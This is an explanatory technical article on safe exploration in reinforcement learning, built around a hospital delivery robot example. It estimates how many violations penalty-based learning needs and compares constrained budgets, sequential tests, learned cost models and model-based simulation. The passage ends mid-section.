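# Training an agent to avoid harm: what penalties cost in violations, and the alternatives of simulation, logged data and shielding

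## How an agent learns from its own violations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to behave by acting and receiving a numerical score for the results. Engineers use it to train game players, robots, driving systems and energy controls. Because the agent learns by trial and error, some of its trials do damage. Researchers call the problem of limiting that damage safe exploration. It is hard because an agent usually has to cause a violation, often several times, before it learns from the penalty to stop. A violation is an outcome that the designers have declared unacceptable, such as a collision or a deleted database.

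### Learning by trial and error

At each step the agent observes a state, which is the situation as its sensors and memory represent it, and picks an action. The action leads to a new state and a reward, a single number that may be negative. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of future rewards, usually with later rewards discounted. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a discount factor of 0.99 per step makes a reward of 1 worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore gives the agent a small, constant incentive to reach rewards sooner.

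Suppose a hospital delivery robot's route passes a blind corner, where it can either slow to walking pace or cut the corner at speed. Cutting the corner saves time, but 1% of trials end in a collision, which is a violation. A trial is one occasion on which the robot cuts the corner. If the robot rounds the corner at speed and a nurse is two steps ahead, it is in an irrecoverable state, meaning that nothing it does can prevent the collision. To avoid hitting the nurse, it had to slow down a few seconds earlier.

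Suppose the designers award 5 points for the time saved and take away 1,000 for a collision. Cutting is then worth 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5 points on average, so slowing down, worth 0, is better. But the robot has only a running estimate of what each action is worth, and after each trial it moves that estimate a fraction of the way towards the reward it just received. If the fraction is one tenth, uneventful cuts raise the estimate for cutting from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.95, and on towards 5. Then a collision brings a reward of −995, and the estimate falls from about 5 to −95 in one step.

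That fall is the lesson, and it cost a collision. (In a longer task the estimate also includes the discounted value of the next state. Over repeated updates, this carries a penalty at the moment of impact back to the decision to speed up.)

The robot still cuts the corner sometimes after that, because it explores, taking actions that look worse to learn more about them. A common scheme, epsilon-greedy, picks the best-looking action most of the time and a random one with a small probability, epsilon. With two actions and an epsilon of 0.1, as in one of Murphy's examples, the robot still cuts the corner on 5% of passes. Each of those passes adds to its exposure, the number of times it takes the unsafe action whether or not harm follows. Exploration can also reverse what the robot has learned. In the arithmetic above, 29 uneventful cuts in a row raise the estimate from −95 to above zero, and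 a run that long has a probability of about 75%. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, warn that epsilon-greedy exploration may crash a helicopter constantly when the chance of a random action is high.

### Why the harm comes before the lesson

*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes model-based learning as estimating from data how actions change states and what rewards they bring, then planning with those estimates. A model-free learner learns the values of actions, or the policy itself, without first building a model of its world.

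The robot above is model-free. For the blind corner, it stores only one number per action. Until the first collision, the number for cutting the corner is the same as it would be for a harmless shortcut, so no calculation on those data can distinguish a dangerous shortcut from a harmless one.

A model helps if it includes the hazard. Given a floor plan, the robot's braking distance and the rate at which people come round the corner, a planner can work out the 1% without hitting anyone. A robot that has to learn its model could still learn about braking distances and foot traffic while moving at walking pace, and infer from them that speed is dangerous, provided that its designers have told it what a collision is and that collisions are bad. Without that information, a hazard missing from the robot's experience will be missing from its model too, so a robot with a model still needs to explore.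 Murphy makes this point about both model-based and model-free learners, and notes that model-free methods in particular may need a great many interactions before they find a good policy.

An agent with neither a model nor any other prior knowledge can learn what to avoid only by committing violations. García and Fernández observe that random exploration has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) discusses a simplified version known as the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one of two actions brings unbounded positive reward, the other brings unbounded negative reward, and nothing marks which is which. No algorithm can do better than guess. Any guarantee of safe learning must therefore rest on some extra assumption. For instance, the designers may know the safety rule in advance, a mentor may be available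 to answer questions, or the agent may have a fallback action that is always safe.

Liaw and Plaut give the agent a safe fallback, which is to abstain for a reward of zero. They also assume that the rewards for acting in two situations differ by at most a constant times the distance between the situations, so the agent can judge an action it has not tried from evidence in similar situations. A robot that has clipped a linen cart at one corner has evidence about the next corner, if the two corners are similar in the measurements it takes. The agent begins with a policy that works in familiar situations. In each new situation it either follows that policy or abstains, and it acts only in a trusted region where the evidence so far does not show harm.

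When the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what would have happened if it had acted. Liaw and Plaut prove that if every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee that its average shortfall against the best possible choices will shrink towards zero. Their own guarantee also weakens exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows, which matters a good deal for a robot that steers by camera, because images have many dimensions.

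Another theoretical paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), presents what it calls a fundamental negative result for safe exploration, and concludes that the field's usual standards of success are unsuitable in environments that can destroy the agent. Safe exploration is easier in practice, because engineers seldom start with no knowledge of the environment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) notes that a little prior knowledge can be enough to tell which option is safer, and that real projects often just hard-code the avoidance of catastrophic behaviour. Hard-coding works for hazards that somebody has anticipated, but *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that in complex tasks some parts of the environment are always unknown, and the agent has to learn about the unsafe states in them without visiting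 them.

### Safe during training, or only afterwards

A trained policy can be harmless even if its training caused harm. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), an announcement of a set of test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that learns to assemble widgets. Early in training, the arm may flail at random and hit a person working nearby. People in the factory where the arm learns are exposed to this behaviour, even though the buyer of the trained arm never sees it. Violations like this, which happen in the real system while the agent is still learning, are called training-time violations, and a test of the final policy does not count them.

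Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced those environments in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which proposes measuring violations during training separately from those of the final policy. They record the final policy's return and violations, along with a cost rate, which is the sum of all costs incurred during training divided by the number of steps. The two measures of violations diverged when they trained PPO, a standard algorithm, with and without a penalty that adapts during training, in 18 simulated environments. By the end of training, the penalised agent's excess over the permitted cost was only 2.6% of the unpenalised agent's. Its cost rate over the whole of training was still about a quarter of the unpenalised agent's, though some of that was cost it was permitted to incur. It also earned only 24% of the unpenalised agent's return. For the delivery robot,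 the 2.6% corresponds to its behaviour in the corridor after release, and the cost rate to its behaviour there during the months of training.

Ray and colleagues concede that a cost rate can be misleading, because a long period with few violations lowers the average and hides many early ones. A hospital would also want to know the total number of collisions.

The adaptive penalty in that experiment is a Lagrangian method, the most common type of method for this problem. *ProSh* (2025), which proposes an alternative, notes that Lagrangian methods can converge towards a safe policy but do not formally guarantee safety, either during training or for the policy they produce.

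### A penalty in the reward, or a cost kept apart

The 1,000-point penalty above counted toward the same total as the 5 points for speed. Designers usually discourage harm this way, which requires them to set an exchange rate between harm and performance. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an extreme example, in which the reward has to balance a pedestrian's life against battery efficiency. Ray and colleagues identify two problems with this practice. First, designers can't check before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too severe a one may prevent the agent from learning anything. Second, a fixed exchange rate doesn't account for a requirement to be safe during training, even if the final policy is safe.

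The alternative is a cost signal, a record of violations kept apart from the reward. In the simplest form the cost is 1 at any step with a violation and 0 otherwise. The designers then state how much cost they will tolerate per episode, the cost budget, and training looks for the best policy within it. The formal name for this set-up is a constrained Markov decision process, a Markov decision process being the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards. With *r* for reward, *c* for cost, *d* for the budget and *T* for the last step of the episode, the problem is:

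> choose the policy π that maximises E[*r*₀ + *r*₁ + … + *r*_T] subject to E[*c*₀ + *c*₁ + … + *c*_T] ≤ *d*

E stands for the expected value, the average over all episodes the policy could produce. If the robot passes the blind corner 20 times in a shift and always cuts it, its expected cost is 0.2 collisions per shift. A budget of 0.05 allows an average of five cuts per shift, which would cause an average of one collision every 20 shifts.

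The budget limits an average, which is looser than the word "constraint" may suggest. *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study on heating and cooling control, notes that its adaptive penalty likewise constrains the average violation but not each step. Ray and colleagues mention stricter versions, which limit the probability that total cost passes some threshold, the average cost of the worst outcomes, or the expected cost in every state. Designers can also set the budget to zero. Gu, Yang and colleagues, in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, caution that this can ruin performance on the task. At the blind corner, though, it would add only a few seconds to each delivery.

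One reason to state a budget is accountability. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a budget is a claim about the system that others can check, report and contest, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as raising a budget would, but can pass for routine tuning. They do not want constraints everywhere, since penalties may suit soft preferences and a policy that keeps within its budget on the training data may exceed it on new data. A more basic objection is that designers can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function, so constraints only move the specification problem. Ray and colleagues reply that a rule against striking people stays valid whatever task the robot has, while a reward for one task may be useless for the next. That is a fair argument for writing the rule down separately, though it does not show that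 designers will write it correctly.

With a separate cost signal, the robot still has to collide before it can learn to avoid collisions. If the cost is 1 on impact, the signal stays at zero until the first impact, so until then the robot learns no more about the danger than it did with a penalty. The designers' choice of what to record matters more. The benchmark *CRAX* (2026) includes some costs that register collisions and others that register any breach of a speed limit. A speed cost would register every time the robot cut the blind corner, including the 99 times in 100 when it hit no one, so the robot could learn to slow down before its first collision. But the designers would have to know beforehand that the corner was dangerous.

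The designers can respond in four ways. They can accept some collisions in the real corridor and penalise each one until the robot slows down. They can build a simulator of the corridor and let the collisions happen there. They can train the robot on records of past deliveries, so that it takes no actions of its own while it learns. Or they can fit a shield, a component that checks each proposed action and blocks the unsafe ones.

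## Estimating how many violations a penalty will need

Designers who train the delivery robot in the real corridor by penalising each collision can estimate beforehand how many collisions the training will take. The estimate depends on the probability *p* that a trial ends in a violation, the size *C* of the penalty, and the ordinary noise σ. This noise is the standard deviation of the return due to causes other than violations, such as slow lifts, closed doors and crowded corridors.

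### Signal and noise

Averaged over many trials, the penalty lowers the return from cutting the corner by *pC*. That is the signal. Individual returns scatter around their mean with variance σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)*C*². The σ² is the ordinary noise, and the other term comes from the penalty itself, which is zero on most trials and *C* on a few. The average of *n* trials has a standard error, meaning its typical distance from the true mean, equal to the square root of that variance divided by *n*. Setting *pC* equal to *z* standard errors and solving for *n* gives

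> *n* = *z*²(σ² + *p*(1 − *p*)*C*²) / (*pC*)²

A fraction *p* of those trials end in a violation, so the expected number of violations is

> *np* = *z*²(σ²/(*pC*²) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose 1% of trials end in a collision, σ is 10 points, and the designers want the effect to be two standard errors from zero, a distance that chance alone would exceed about 2% of the time.

| Penalty *C* | Share of the variance due to the penalty | Trials needed | Expected violations |
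|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 40,396 | 404 |
| 100 | 50% | 796 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 400 | 4 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 396 | 4 |

Raising the penalty from 10 to 100 prevents nearly 400 collisions. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 prevents four more, and further increases prevent almost none. The number of collisions levels off because a large, rare penalty is itself the main source of noise. Once the penalty causes most of the noise, making it ten times larger makes both the signal and the noise ten times stronger.

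By then the robot is in effect counting collisions. A count of *k* rare events has a standard error of about √*k*, so it is *z* standard errors from zero when *k* is about *z*². The robot therefore needs about four collisions for *z* = 2 and nine for *z* = 3, however severe the penalty. The two sources of noise are about equal when *C* is σ/√*p*, which is 100 here. At that penalty or above, the number of collisions needed is at most about twice the minimum of *z*².

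Four collisions is an optimistic estimate. It is an average, and about 2% of robots would get through 400 trials without any. Even when collisions occur, the measured effect is less than two standard errors in roughly half of all training runs. To reach two standard errors in about five runs out of six, the designers should plan for *z* = 3.

The robot also has to weigh the penalty against the 5 points it saves by cutting. With a penalty of 1,000, cutting is worse than slowing down by 5 points on average, which is half the signal in the table with the same noise. Detecting it takes four times as many trials, or 1,600, and about 16 collisions. (With a penalty of 10 or 100, cutting remains the better choice however much the robot learns. How large a penalty must be to change the best policy is a matter for the next section.)

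In the previous section, one collision was enough to make cutting look bad, but uneventful trials could soon reverse that. Moving the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new reward is like averaging over roughly the last 19 trials. To average over 400 trials, the robot would have to move the estimate only about one two-hundredth of the way each time. One collision would then lower the estimate from 5 to about 0, and a second would make it negative.

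### When one violation is enough

The calculation above assumes that the robot learns about harm only from its return, which combines the effects of collisions and slow lifts. If harm instead has its own label, as with a cost signal, and safe actions never cause harm, then a single violation proves that an action is unsafe.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) begins with a multi-armed bandit, a simplified learning problem in which the agent repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of actions and its situation never changes. After each choice, the agent receives a damage signal of 0 or 1. The algorithm starts with every action on a list of candidates and removes an action the first time it causes damage. It never removes a safe action, because a safe action never triggers the signal. An unsafe action with violation probability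 *p* stays on the list for 1/*p* trials on average. Cutting the blind corner would therefore stay on the list for about 100 trials and cause exactly one collision.

The expected exposure is at most the sum of 1/*p* over all unsafe actions. Castellano and colleagues contrast this with the search for the best action, in which a learner must keep retrying inferior actions for as long as it runs. They conclude that finding the safe actions is different from finding the best one, and easier.

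Exposures can far outnumber violations. Suppose the robot's building has 20 corners, five of them blind with a 1% risk of collision per pass, and the robot speeds round one chosen at random from those it has not yet ruled out. By the same reasoning, it finds all five after five collisions, which take about 500 passes round blind corners and about 3,900 passes in all. If the risk were one in 10,000, it would still have five collisions, but after about 50,000 exposures. Under this rule, a rarer hazard doesn't need more violations, but the robot takes much longer to find it.

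The rule fails when safe behaviour is sometimes followed by harm. Visitors looking at their phones will occasionally walk into a robot that has slowed to walking pace. If that happens once in 1,000 passes, the algorithm will prohibit slowing down after about 1,000 passes, and eventually the robot will have no permitted action left.

### Testing against a tolerated rate of harm

When designers tolerate some background harm, the agent has to distinguish a high rate of harm from a lower, tolerable one. Castellano and colleagues use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. After each trial, the test compares the likelihood of the results so far if the action is unsafe with their likelihood if it is tolerable.

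Suppose the designers tolerate collisions on 1% of trials and want to detect any action whose collision rate reaches 2%. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. Each collision adds the natural logarithm of 0.02/0.01, or about 0.69, and each trial without a collision subtracts the natural logarithm of 0.99/0.98, or about 0.01, so about 68 collision-free trials cancel one collision. If the designers accept a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a tolerable action, they reject an action when its score reaches the natural logarithm of 1/0.05, or about 3.0.

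An action with a true rate of 2% gains 0.0039 per trial on average, and reaches 3.0 after about 765 trials and 15 collisions. In general, with μ for the unsafe rate, μ − ε for the tolerated rate and α for the chance of a false alarm, the expected number of trials is at most

> 1 + log(1/α) / kl(μ, μ − ε)

where kl, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how easily data can separate the two rates:

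> kl(μ, μ − ε) = μ log(μ/(μ − ε)) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − μ + ε))

The count is so much higher than four because 2% is much harder to distinguish from 1% than from 0%. Separating 1.5% from 1% would take about 2,740 trials and 41 collisions. But an action that caused a collision on 10% of trials would fail the 2% test quickly, after some 50 or 60 trials and five or six collisions. As the tolerated rate falls to zero, the test becomes the earlier rule, which rejects an action at its first violation.

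The test gives no assurance about actions whose rates fall between the two chosen rates, here 1% and 2%. It also can't show that an action is safe, because it stops only on a finding that the action is unsafe. Working out how many violation-free trials are needed to show safety is a separate calculation that belongs with testing before release.

An earlier paper, *Learning to be safe, in finite time* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020), includes simulations of the test. In one, three machines each fail 20% of the time, the unsafe rate is 10% and the tolerated rate is 8%, and the test discards all three machines. The general formula allows about 1,180 trials per machine, but that is for a machine that fails exactly 10% of the time. For one that fails 20% of the time, the same arithmetic gives about 110 trials and 22 failures. Designers don't know the true rate beforehand, so they have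 to plan for the larger number of trials.

In a larger simulation, Castellano and colleagues drew the failure rates of 1,000 machines at random between 0 and 20%. They set the unsafe rate at 10% and the tolerated rate at 5%, and ran the test 16 times for each of several false-alarm settings. At a false-alarm probability of 10%, the formula gives about 112 trials. Unsafe machines needed fewer on average, though a few needed considerably more. In both papers, experiments with other settings showed that a wider gap between the two rates, or a higher tolerance for false alarms, found unsafe machines sooner but discarded more of the safe ones. In the hospital, a false alarm would make the robot creep round an open corner unnecessarily, which seems a minor drawback.

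### Many situations and late harm

The examples so far have involved one corner or a handful, but real agents meet many situations. An agent that stores a separate estimate for each situation has to learn each one from separate violations. If each corner takes at least four collisions to learn, a building with 50 blind corners takes at least 200.

Castellano and colleagues extend their rule to tasks in which actions change the agent's state. The agent marks an action in a given state as unsafe if it causes damage immediately, or if it leads to a state in which every action is already marked. The second condition lets the agent discover irrecoverable states. Once the robot has learned that every action two steps from the nurse ends in a collision, it can mark the action that led there as unsafe without colliding again. The marks spread backwards in this way to the last point at which the robot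 could have slowed down in time.

They prove that the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe action in every state is at most

> (*L* + 1) × (|*S*||*A*|/ρ) × log(|*S*||*A*| + 1)

Here |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions, ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of any transition, and *L* is the lag, the longest wait between an unsafe action and the damage it causes. The bound therefore grows slightly faster than the number of state-action pairs, and a lag of ten steps makes it 11 times larger. Castellano and colleagues call the bound loose. It also assumes that the agent can try any action in any state, which is easy to arrange in a simulator but impossible for an agent moving through a real corridor.

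Their simulated robot gives an idea of the scale. It moves at half a metre per second through a room five metres square with an obstacle in the middle. Dividing its position, heading and steering into coarse steps yields about 28,000 state-action pairs. The robot spent two million episodes learning which pairs were unsafe, with each episode ending after 100 steps or at the first collision. It then learned to drive to a goal using only the actions it had not marked as unsafe, and reached the goal in all 100 test runs at each stage of training. A standard learner that received −100 for each collision reached the goal in 49 of 100 runs after 20,000 episodes, and in the same number after 50,000. This is good evidence that knowing the unsafe actions speeds up learning a task. But the comparison leaves out the two million episodes of preparation, 40 times the 50,000 that the standard learner received,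 and a real robot would have had to go through the collisions in those episodes.

Late harm is also a problem for an agent that learns from a penalty in its return, because everything that happens between the action and the penalty adds noise. If the agent takes ten more actions before the penalty arrives, each adding as much variance as the first, σ² grows elevenfold. The expected count then rises from 8 violations to 48 with a penalty of 100, but only from 4.0 to 4.4 with a penalty of 1,000, so a larger penalty does help against this kind of noise.

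Generalisation lowers the number of violations needed, because evidence from one corner changes a neural network's estimates for others that look similar. If all 50 blind corners were alike in every relevant way, and the network treated them as one situation, four collisions could be enough for all of them. In practice the reduction is likely to be smaller, and generalisation can also stop the network from learning to avoid blind corners. If it cannot tell one blind corner from nine open ones, collisions will follow only 0.1% of those cuts instead of 1%. A penalty of 1,000 then averages 1 point per cut, against 5 points saved, so the robot will keep cutting all ten corners. Further collisions would not correct this unless the robot could first learn to distinguish the corners.

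Prior knowledge also reduces the number of violations needed. In the sequential test, designers can use it to start the score above zero. If they believe, at odds of ten to one, that a blind corner is a 2% hazard rather than a 1% one, they can start at log 10, which is 2.3 of the 3.0 needed. The expected number of collisions then falls from 15 to between three and four. But the 5% limit on false alarms no longer holds by itself, and the reliability of the result depends on how accurate the designers' odds are.

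The minimum of *z*² events applies to whatever triggers the penalty, so a penalty triggered by something harmless, like the speed cost in the previous section, also reduces the number of collisions. If the robot's sensors can detect near misses, the four events it needs can be near misses instead of collisions, provided that both have the same causes.

### Working out which step was to blame

In the examples above, each penalty was tied to the corner the robot was cutting when it hit someone. Suppose instead that a technician finds a dent in the bumper at the end of a shift in which the robot cut 20 blind corners, and the penalty applies to the whole shift. To learn about any one corner, the robot has to compare shifts in which it cut that corner with shifts in which it did not, and collisions at the other 19 add noise to the comparison. The variance is 20 times larger, so the robot needs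 20 times as many collisions. With a penalty of 1,000, that means about 80 collisions at that corner instead of four. A larger penalty does not help, because it increases the noise from the other corners as much as the signal from this one.

Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, try to recover the missing information with a learned model. They assume that nobody has specified a cost function or a budget, and that the only feedback is one label, safe or unsafe, for a whole trajectory (the sequence of states and actions in an episode or part of one). Their model processes the trajectory step by step and gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The product of the scores is the estimated probability that the whole trajectory is safe. If 99 steps score 1 and one step scores 0.05, that one step lowers the estimate to 5%. Training adjusts the scores until the products match the labels. Because the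 model is trained on many different trajectories, it can learn to give low scores to steps that appear mostly in unsafe ones.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the negative logarithm of each score can serve as that step's cost in a standard constrained method. Low and Kumar use PPO with an adaptive penalty, the combination that Ray and colleagues tested, and aim for at least 90% of trajectories to be safe. Because the scores can never exceed 1, nothing the agent does later can make up for earlier harm, which seems right for collisions.

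They tested the method, which they call TraCeS, on 12 simulated control tasks. A script labelled a trajectory unsafe if its total cost exceeded a budget of 25, with both the cost and the budget hidden from the agent. In the eight tasks they report in most detail, the final policy's average cost was between 11 and 24. An agent that was given the true costs and the budget went slightly over budget in three of the eight. TraCeS earned between 79% and 99% of that agent's reward in seven tasks, and more than it in the eighth.

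This shows that an agent can learn to behave safely without anyone telling it which step was wrong, but it needs many labels. Each of the eight tasks took between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled trajectories, and a trajectory with 25 costly steps could still count as safe. Low and Kumar had also first trained the model on existing recorded trajectories until it labelled about 95% of them correctly. A rival method that was given the budget needed more labels than TraCeS in six of the eight tasks and fewer in the other two.

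The model also tends to assign the most cost late. The inferred cost usually peaked when the running total reached 25, and was highest in the five steps just after that. Earlier steps that added to the total were assigned some cost, but less. If a robot's mistake was to speed up several seconds before an impact, a late cost falls on the wrong action, and the learning algorithm still has to trace it back to the decision to speed up.

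### Keeping to a budget exactly

An agent with a violation budget must estimate how bad an action is, which is harder than recognising that it is bad. The robot's budget of 0.05 collisions per shift allows five cuts at a 1% risk. If it overestimates the risk as 1.25%, it will make only four cuts and lose 5 points a shift. If it underestimates the risk as 0.8%, it will make slightly more than six and exceed the budget. The relative standard error of a count of *k* is about 1/√*k*, so the robot needs about 64 collisions to estimate the rate to within 25% at two standard errors, and about 400 to estimate it to within 10%.

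Theorists study this problem through sample complexity, the number of samples an algorithm needs to guarantee, with high probability, a policy whose return is within ε of the best. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2021) found that the number of constraints has little effect on sample complexity. That number appears only inside a logarithm in the paper's bound, because the agent can use the same samples to learn about every constraint. For a task with 100 states, two actions and 20 steps per episode, and a 5% chance that the guarantee fails, going from one constraint to 100 raises the bound by about a quarter.

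How strictly the agent must comply matters much more. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, compare two standards for the finished policy. Under relaxed feasibility, it may exceed the budget by up to ε. Under strict feasibility, it may not exceed the budget at all. With *S* states, *A* actions and a discount factor γ, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of samples are

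> relaxed: *SA* / ((1 − γ)³ε²)
>
> strict: *SA* / ((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²)

The relaxed figure is the same as for learning with no constraint. The strict figure depends on ζ, the Slater constant, which is the widest margin by which any policy can stay within the budget. For the robot, ζ is 0.05 collisions per shift, since a robot that always slows down has no collisions. Vaswani and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than the strict figure in the worst case, so the gap between the two figures comes from the problem, not their method. With γ = 0.99, the strict figure is 100 times the relaxed one if ζ is 10, and 10,000 times if ζ is 1.

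They explain the gap with an example that has only two actions. One earns 100 points and exceeds the budget by 0.1, while the other earns nothing and stays 0.1 below it. The best policy uses each action half the time and earns 50 points on average. If the agent wrongly estimates that the second action stays only 0.09 below the budget, it has to use that action 52.6% of the time to comply by its own estimate, and it earns 47.4 on average. The error of 0.01 reduces the average by 2.6 points. If both margins were 0.02 instead of 0.1, the same error would reduce it by nearly 17.

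Under the relaxed standard, the agent can loosen the budget by slightly more than its likely error and lose no reward. Under the strict standard, it has to tighten the budget by its likely error, and it gives up more reward the thinner the margin is. To keep that loss below ε, it has to estimate costs to within about ε(1 − γ)ζ. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of this allowed error, which produces the extra factor. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) derives the same factor by rescaling the error in the same way.

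Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that can produce a sample for any state and action, so violations during learning hurt nobody. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, drop that assumption and let the agent learn by acting. With *H* steps per episode, their algorithm needs about *SAH*³/ε² episodes for relaxed compliance and *SAH*⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict compliance, so the same gap between the two appears here. Strict compliance again describes only the policy the algorithm returns at the end. While it learns, the agent can exceed its budget, and the proof limits only the total excess. An episode that stays under budget can also offset one that goes over, although it does not undo an injury to a nurse in the other episode.

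A limit on the total can still be high. With an ε of 0.1, the relaxed formula gives 160 million episodes for the task with 100 states, two actions and 20 steps, before constants and logarithms. An average excess of 0.1 per episode would add up to 16 million units of cost. These are worst-case figures, and an agent that generalises well may need far fewer episodes. Designers can use the formula to see what makes a problem harder, but the signal-to-noise calculation is more useful for forecasting the number of collisions.

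A training method can also require every policy the agent tries during training to stay within the budget. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2023) does this by adding a term to the objective that falls without limit as the expected cost approaches the budget, so the agent improves its policy while staying within the budget. Near the limit, the agent has to measure its costs very precisely and take small steps. The number of samples grows as 1/ε⁶, compared with 1/ε⁴ for the best similar method, which uses a simulator and meets its constraints only on average over training. Halving ε therefore takes 64 times as many samples instead of 16. The guarantee holds with high probability and, like the budget, covers only the expected cost.

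## Setting the penalty and keeping the lesson

At the blind corner, cutting saves 5 points and ends in a collision 1% of the time, so the penalty for a collision must exceed 5/0.01 = 500 points to change the best policy. Just above 500, cutting is only slightly worse than slowing down, and the robot needs many collisions to detect the difference. By the arithmetic in the previous section, detecting it at two standard errors takes about 147 collisions with a penalty of 600, 16 with 1,000, seven with 2,000 and five with 5,000. Designers who can estimate the break-even penalty should therefore start at several times that value, but going beyond ten times prevents almost no further collisions.

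### How large a fixed penalty must be

The corner is a simple case, because the points saved and the collision come almost together. In longer tasks an agent can collect rewards for many steps between a mistake and the violation it leads to, and discounting shrinks a penalty that arrives late. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, derive a penalty that is large enough in any such task, provided that outcomes are not random. The designers have to specify which states are violations. They need not know which states are irrecoverable, but a violation must follow within *H* steps of entering one, whatever the agent does. After a violation the agent stays where it is and receives −*C* at every later step. With rewards between r_min and r_max and a discount factor of γ, a safe action is always worth more than an unsafe one if

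> *C* > (r_max − r_min)/γ^*H* − r_max

The proof compares the worst safe future with the best unsafe one. After a safe action the agent can stay safe for ever, and even if it earns the minimum at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). After an unsafe action it can at best earn the maximum for *H* steps and then −*C* for ever, which is worth

> (r_max(1 − γ^*H*) − *C*γ^*H*)/(1 − γ)

Requiring the second quantity to be smaller than the first, and solving for *C*, gives the condition.

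For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, *C* must exceed 0.106 if the longest delay is 10 steps and 1.73 if it is 100. These values are small because the agent receives the penalty at every step forever after a violation. Designers who end the episode at a violation must apply the whole penalty at once, which is *C*/(1 − γ), or 10.6 and 173. In the 10-step case, the agent can collect rewards worth at most 9.6 before the violation, and a penalty of 10.6 that arrives 10 steps later is worth −9.6 after discounting. A designer who applied 0.106 only once would set the penalty 100 times too low.

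The penalty needed also depends on the sign of the ordinary rewards. Suppose the robot earns nothing at best and loses up to a point per step for being slow. A crash that ends the episode also ends the losses, so the robot has a reason to crash, and the one-off penalty needed for a 10-step delay rises from 10.6 to 111. Some standard test tasks instead discourage crashing by giving the agent a constant bonus for every step it survives. Thomas and colleagues removed that bonus from their experiments so that the agent would not learn safety from the task reward alone.

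Random outcomes raise the requirement much further. Suppose an unsafe action leads to a violation within *H* steps with probability at least *q*, and a safe action leads to one with probability at most *p*. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a rare hazard, the argument then gives

> *C* > (1 − *q*γ^*H*)/(*q*γ^*H* − *p*)

With *q* at 1%, a delay of two steps and no risk from safe actions, *C* must exceed 101, which is equivalent to a one-off penalty of about 10,100. If the violation were certain, the one-off penalty would need to be about 2. When safe actions carry some risk, the required penalty is higher, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches *q*γ^*H*. Thomas and colleagues outlined this extension but did not test it. Their version uses a single threshold to separate safe actions from unsafe ones, which makes *q* no larger than *p*, so no penalty satisfies the condition. Designers need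 two thresholds with a gap between them.

A penalty of 10,100 is also far larger than the 500 that is enough at the blind corner. The general formula allows for a case where the unsafe action earns the maximum reward forever and the safe one earns nothing, but the robot's designers know that only 5 points are at stake. The formula is most useful when nobody can estimate how much the agent could gain from a violation.

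### Penalising violations that have not happened

Even a penalty of the right size teaches nothing until a violation triggers it. Thomas and colleagues let most of those violations happen inside a learned model. Their algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), first collects some data with a random policy and then repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real task for one episode and stores what happened.
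2. It refits a set of neural networks that predict the next state and the reward.
3. It recalculates *C* from the formula, using the smallest and largest rewards so far.
4. Starting from states it has really visited, it runs its policy for 10 steps inside the models and trains on the results, with nine imagined samples for every real one.

When an imagined run reaches a state that the designers listed as a violation, the algorithm assigns that state a value of −*C*/(1 − γ). A delivery robot trained this way could learn to slow down because its model predicted a collision, without having a real one. The runs should be longer than *H* so that they reach the collision, but prediction errors build up with every step. Runs of ten steps worked slightly better than runs of five.

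The safety proof is for a more cautious version, in which the agent assumes the worst of all the next states possible under its models. The proof requires the true next state to always be among them, and it covers only states where some action still looks good enough under this worst-case assumption. In practice, assuming the worst made the agent too conservative and harmed exploration, so the tested algorithm averages over the models instead, and the proof does not apply to it.

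In the tests, four simulated bodies had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without the head touching the ground. SMBPO matched or beat four model-free safety methods on reward with "a fraction of the violations". The paper plots the violation totals but doesn't list them, so designers cannot use it to predict how many violations to expect. With the penalty set to zero, SMBPO learned about as fast but committed more violations, which suggests that the penalty accounts for part of the improvement and the model for the rest. Training starts with random data from the real task, so the first violations are real.

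### Too small and too large

When Thomas and colleagues fixed *C* by hand, larger values led to substantially fewer violations and slower learning. The best compromise varies by task, and *CRAX*, the benchmark from June 2026, shows roughly how much across eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Each method had ten training runs of 500 million steps, and a final policy counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25.

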